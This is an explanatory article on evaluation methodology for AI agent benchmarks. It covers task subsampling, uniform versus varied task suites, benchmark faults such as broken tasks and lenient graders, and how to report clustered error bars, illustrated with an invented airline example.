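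With a fifth of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, Category Partition typically came within 1.8 points of an agent's full score, compared with 3.3 for random selection. For GPT 5.2 Codex, it reduced the cost from $225 to $47 with an error of 0.8 points. A random fifth typically cost about $45, so nearly all of the saving came from running fewer tasks. Category Partition had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks, but on a set of programming contest problems its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. At first it picks as many tasks from small groups as from large ones, and it picks the longest tasks first, so without weights its sample can be badly unbalanced.

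Choosing tasks that a language model judges difficult would suit a developer looking for bugs, but not someone reporting a score. On SWE-bench Verified, the best such method found 53 failures in 100 tasks, compared with about 27 for random selection, but its estimate of the overall success rate was off by 25.8 points. Even an accurate selection method only reproduces the full suite's score, including any bias that comes from the suite's lack of variety.

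### When uniform tasks are better

A uniform suite is often better for answering a narrow question. All its tasks can share one environment and one grading program, so each additional task takes little extra work to add. A developer can also run the suite after every change to a system and compare the results directly. Uniformity can also make it easier to see why a system fails. To find out whether long solutions cause an agent's failures, the airline should compare short and long tasks with the same request type and booking system. If most of the long tasks were complaints, the airline couldn't tell whether length or subject caused the failures.

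*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes good use of uniformity. It translates 100 maths templates into 15 languages and generates 20 problems from each translation, 30,000 in all. Because the calculations are the same in every language, the comparison avoids the differences in difficulty between unrelated national tests. The paper estimates that a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. This result supports a claim about grade-school maths in different languages, but it is weak evidence of how well models write letters in Marathi.

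Templates also make flawed problems easier to fix. Enevoldsen and colleagues generated 20 problems from every template and reviewed those that Claude Opus 4.8 got wrong. One question asked how much more likely one dice result was than another, which could mean a ratio or a difference in percentage points. Correcting the template corrected every problem made from it, but an error that nobody notices in a template can likewise affect every problem made from it.

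A more varied suite can have more faults because each new environment needs its own setup and checks. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined OSWorld, a suite of computer tasks that partly relied on live websites. Changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 points. Uniform suites can have serious faults too. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks were deliberately impossible, and on those tasks the grader passed any agent that left the records unchanged. An agent that did nothing could therefore score 38%, more than GPT-4o did.

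If checking hours are fixed, adding templates leaves less time to check each one. Suppose an agent solves 90% of sound tasks and no faulty ones. It would score about 88% on a carefully checked suite with 2% faulty tasks and 81% on a more varied suite with 10%. A reader could mistake the 7-point difference for evidence that the agent copes badly with variety. It is better to add templates only as fast as people can check them.

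### What to report

*Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends defining precisely what a test measures and what it leaves out, and says that more diverse items support broader conclusions. Readers can judge how diverse the items are only if they know how the tasks are related, and reports often leave out such information. None of the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed met all of their reporting criteria, which include stating the ability measured, the effect of known flaws and the statistical uncertainty.

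For the airline's suite, an adequate report could fit in a short table. The figures continue the invented example.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Population claimed | Written requests to this airline over the past year, in its two booking systems; not phone calls |
| Tasks and clusters | 600 tasks from 60 templates, with five templates in each of 12 cells |
| Overall score | 76%, weighted by each cell's share of real requests |
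| Clustered error | 6.0 points either way (3.6 if the tasks were independent) |
| Results by group | 90% on short tasks (margin 8 points) and 50% on long ones (margin 10) |
| Perturbed tasks | 75% after changing names, dates and prices |
| Held-out tasks | 71% on 200 tasks from 20 new templates (margin about 10) |

The held-out score is 5 points below the main one, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size. The report should also give results for each template, at least in a data file, so that others can find faulty templates or apply the weights of a different airline.

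The number of clusters should reflect where the tasks came from. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) uses 22 maths problems but describes its breadth as eight structures, because the other problems are variations on those structures. The right level for counting clusters can be hard to see. GSM-Symbolic has 250 templates in three difficulty sets, but all derive from 100 original problems. When Qiu split the templates within each set to test a prediction, most of the original problems in the trial data also appeared in the test data, so Qiu had to repeat the analysis, splitting by original problem instead.

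The error bar also has to reflect the population of questions that the result is claimed to cover. NIST recommends disclosing the assumptions behind the calculation and suggests using mixed models to separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In one comparison, models averaged about 83% on both table puzzles and logic problems, but answered the same question more consistently on the table puzzles. More runs per question would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic problems, while more questions would reduce it more on the table puzzles.

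If a suite has very few clusters, its own results can't provide a reliable error bar, but earlier results may. Qiu compared the two approaches on sets of 100 maths problems from ten templates. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time when Qiu resampled the ten templates, and 93% of the time when Qiu widened the ordinary interval using a ρ estimated from other problems. With 40 tasks from a single SWE-bench repository, resampling never worked because there was only one repository to resample, but widening the interval this way gave coverage close to 95%. When Qiu counted a maths problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the widened intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time, so a report that uses this kind of scoring should include a warning that its error bar is probably too narrow.
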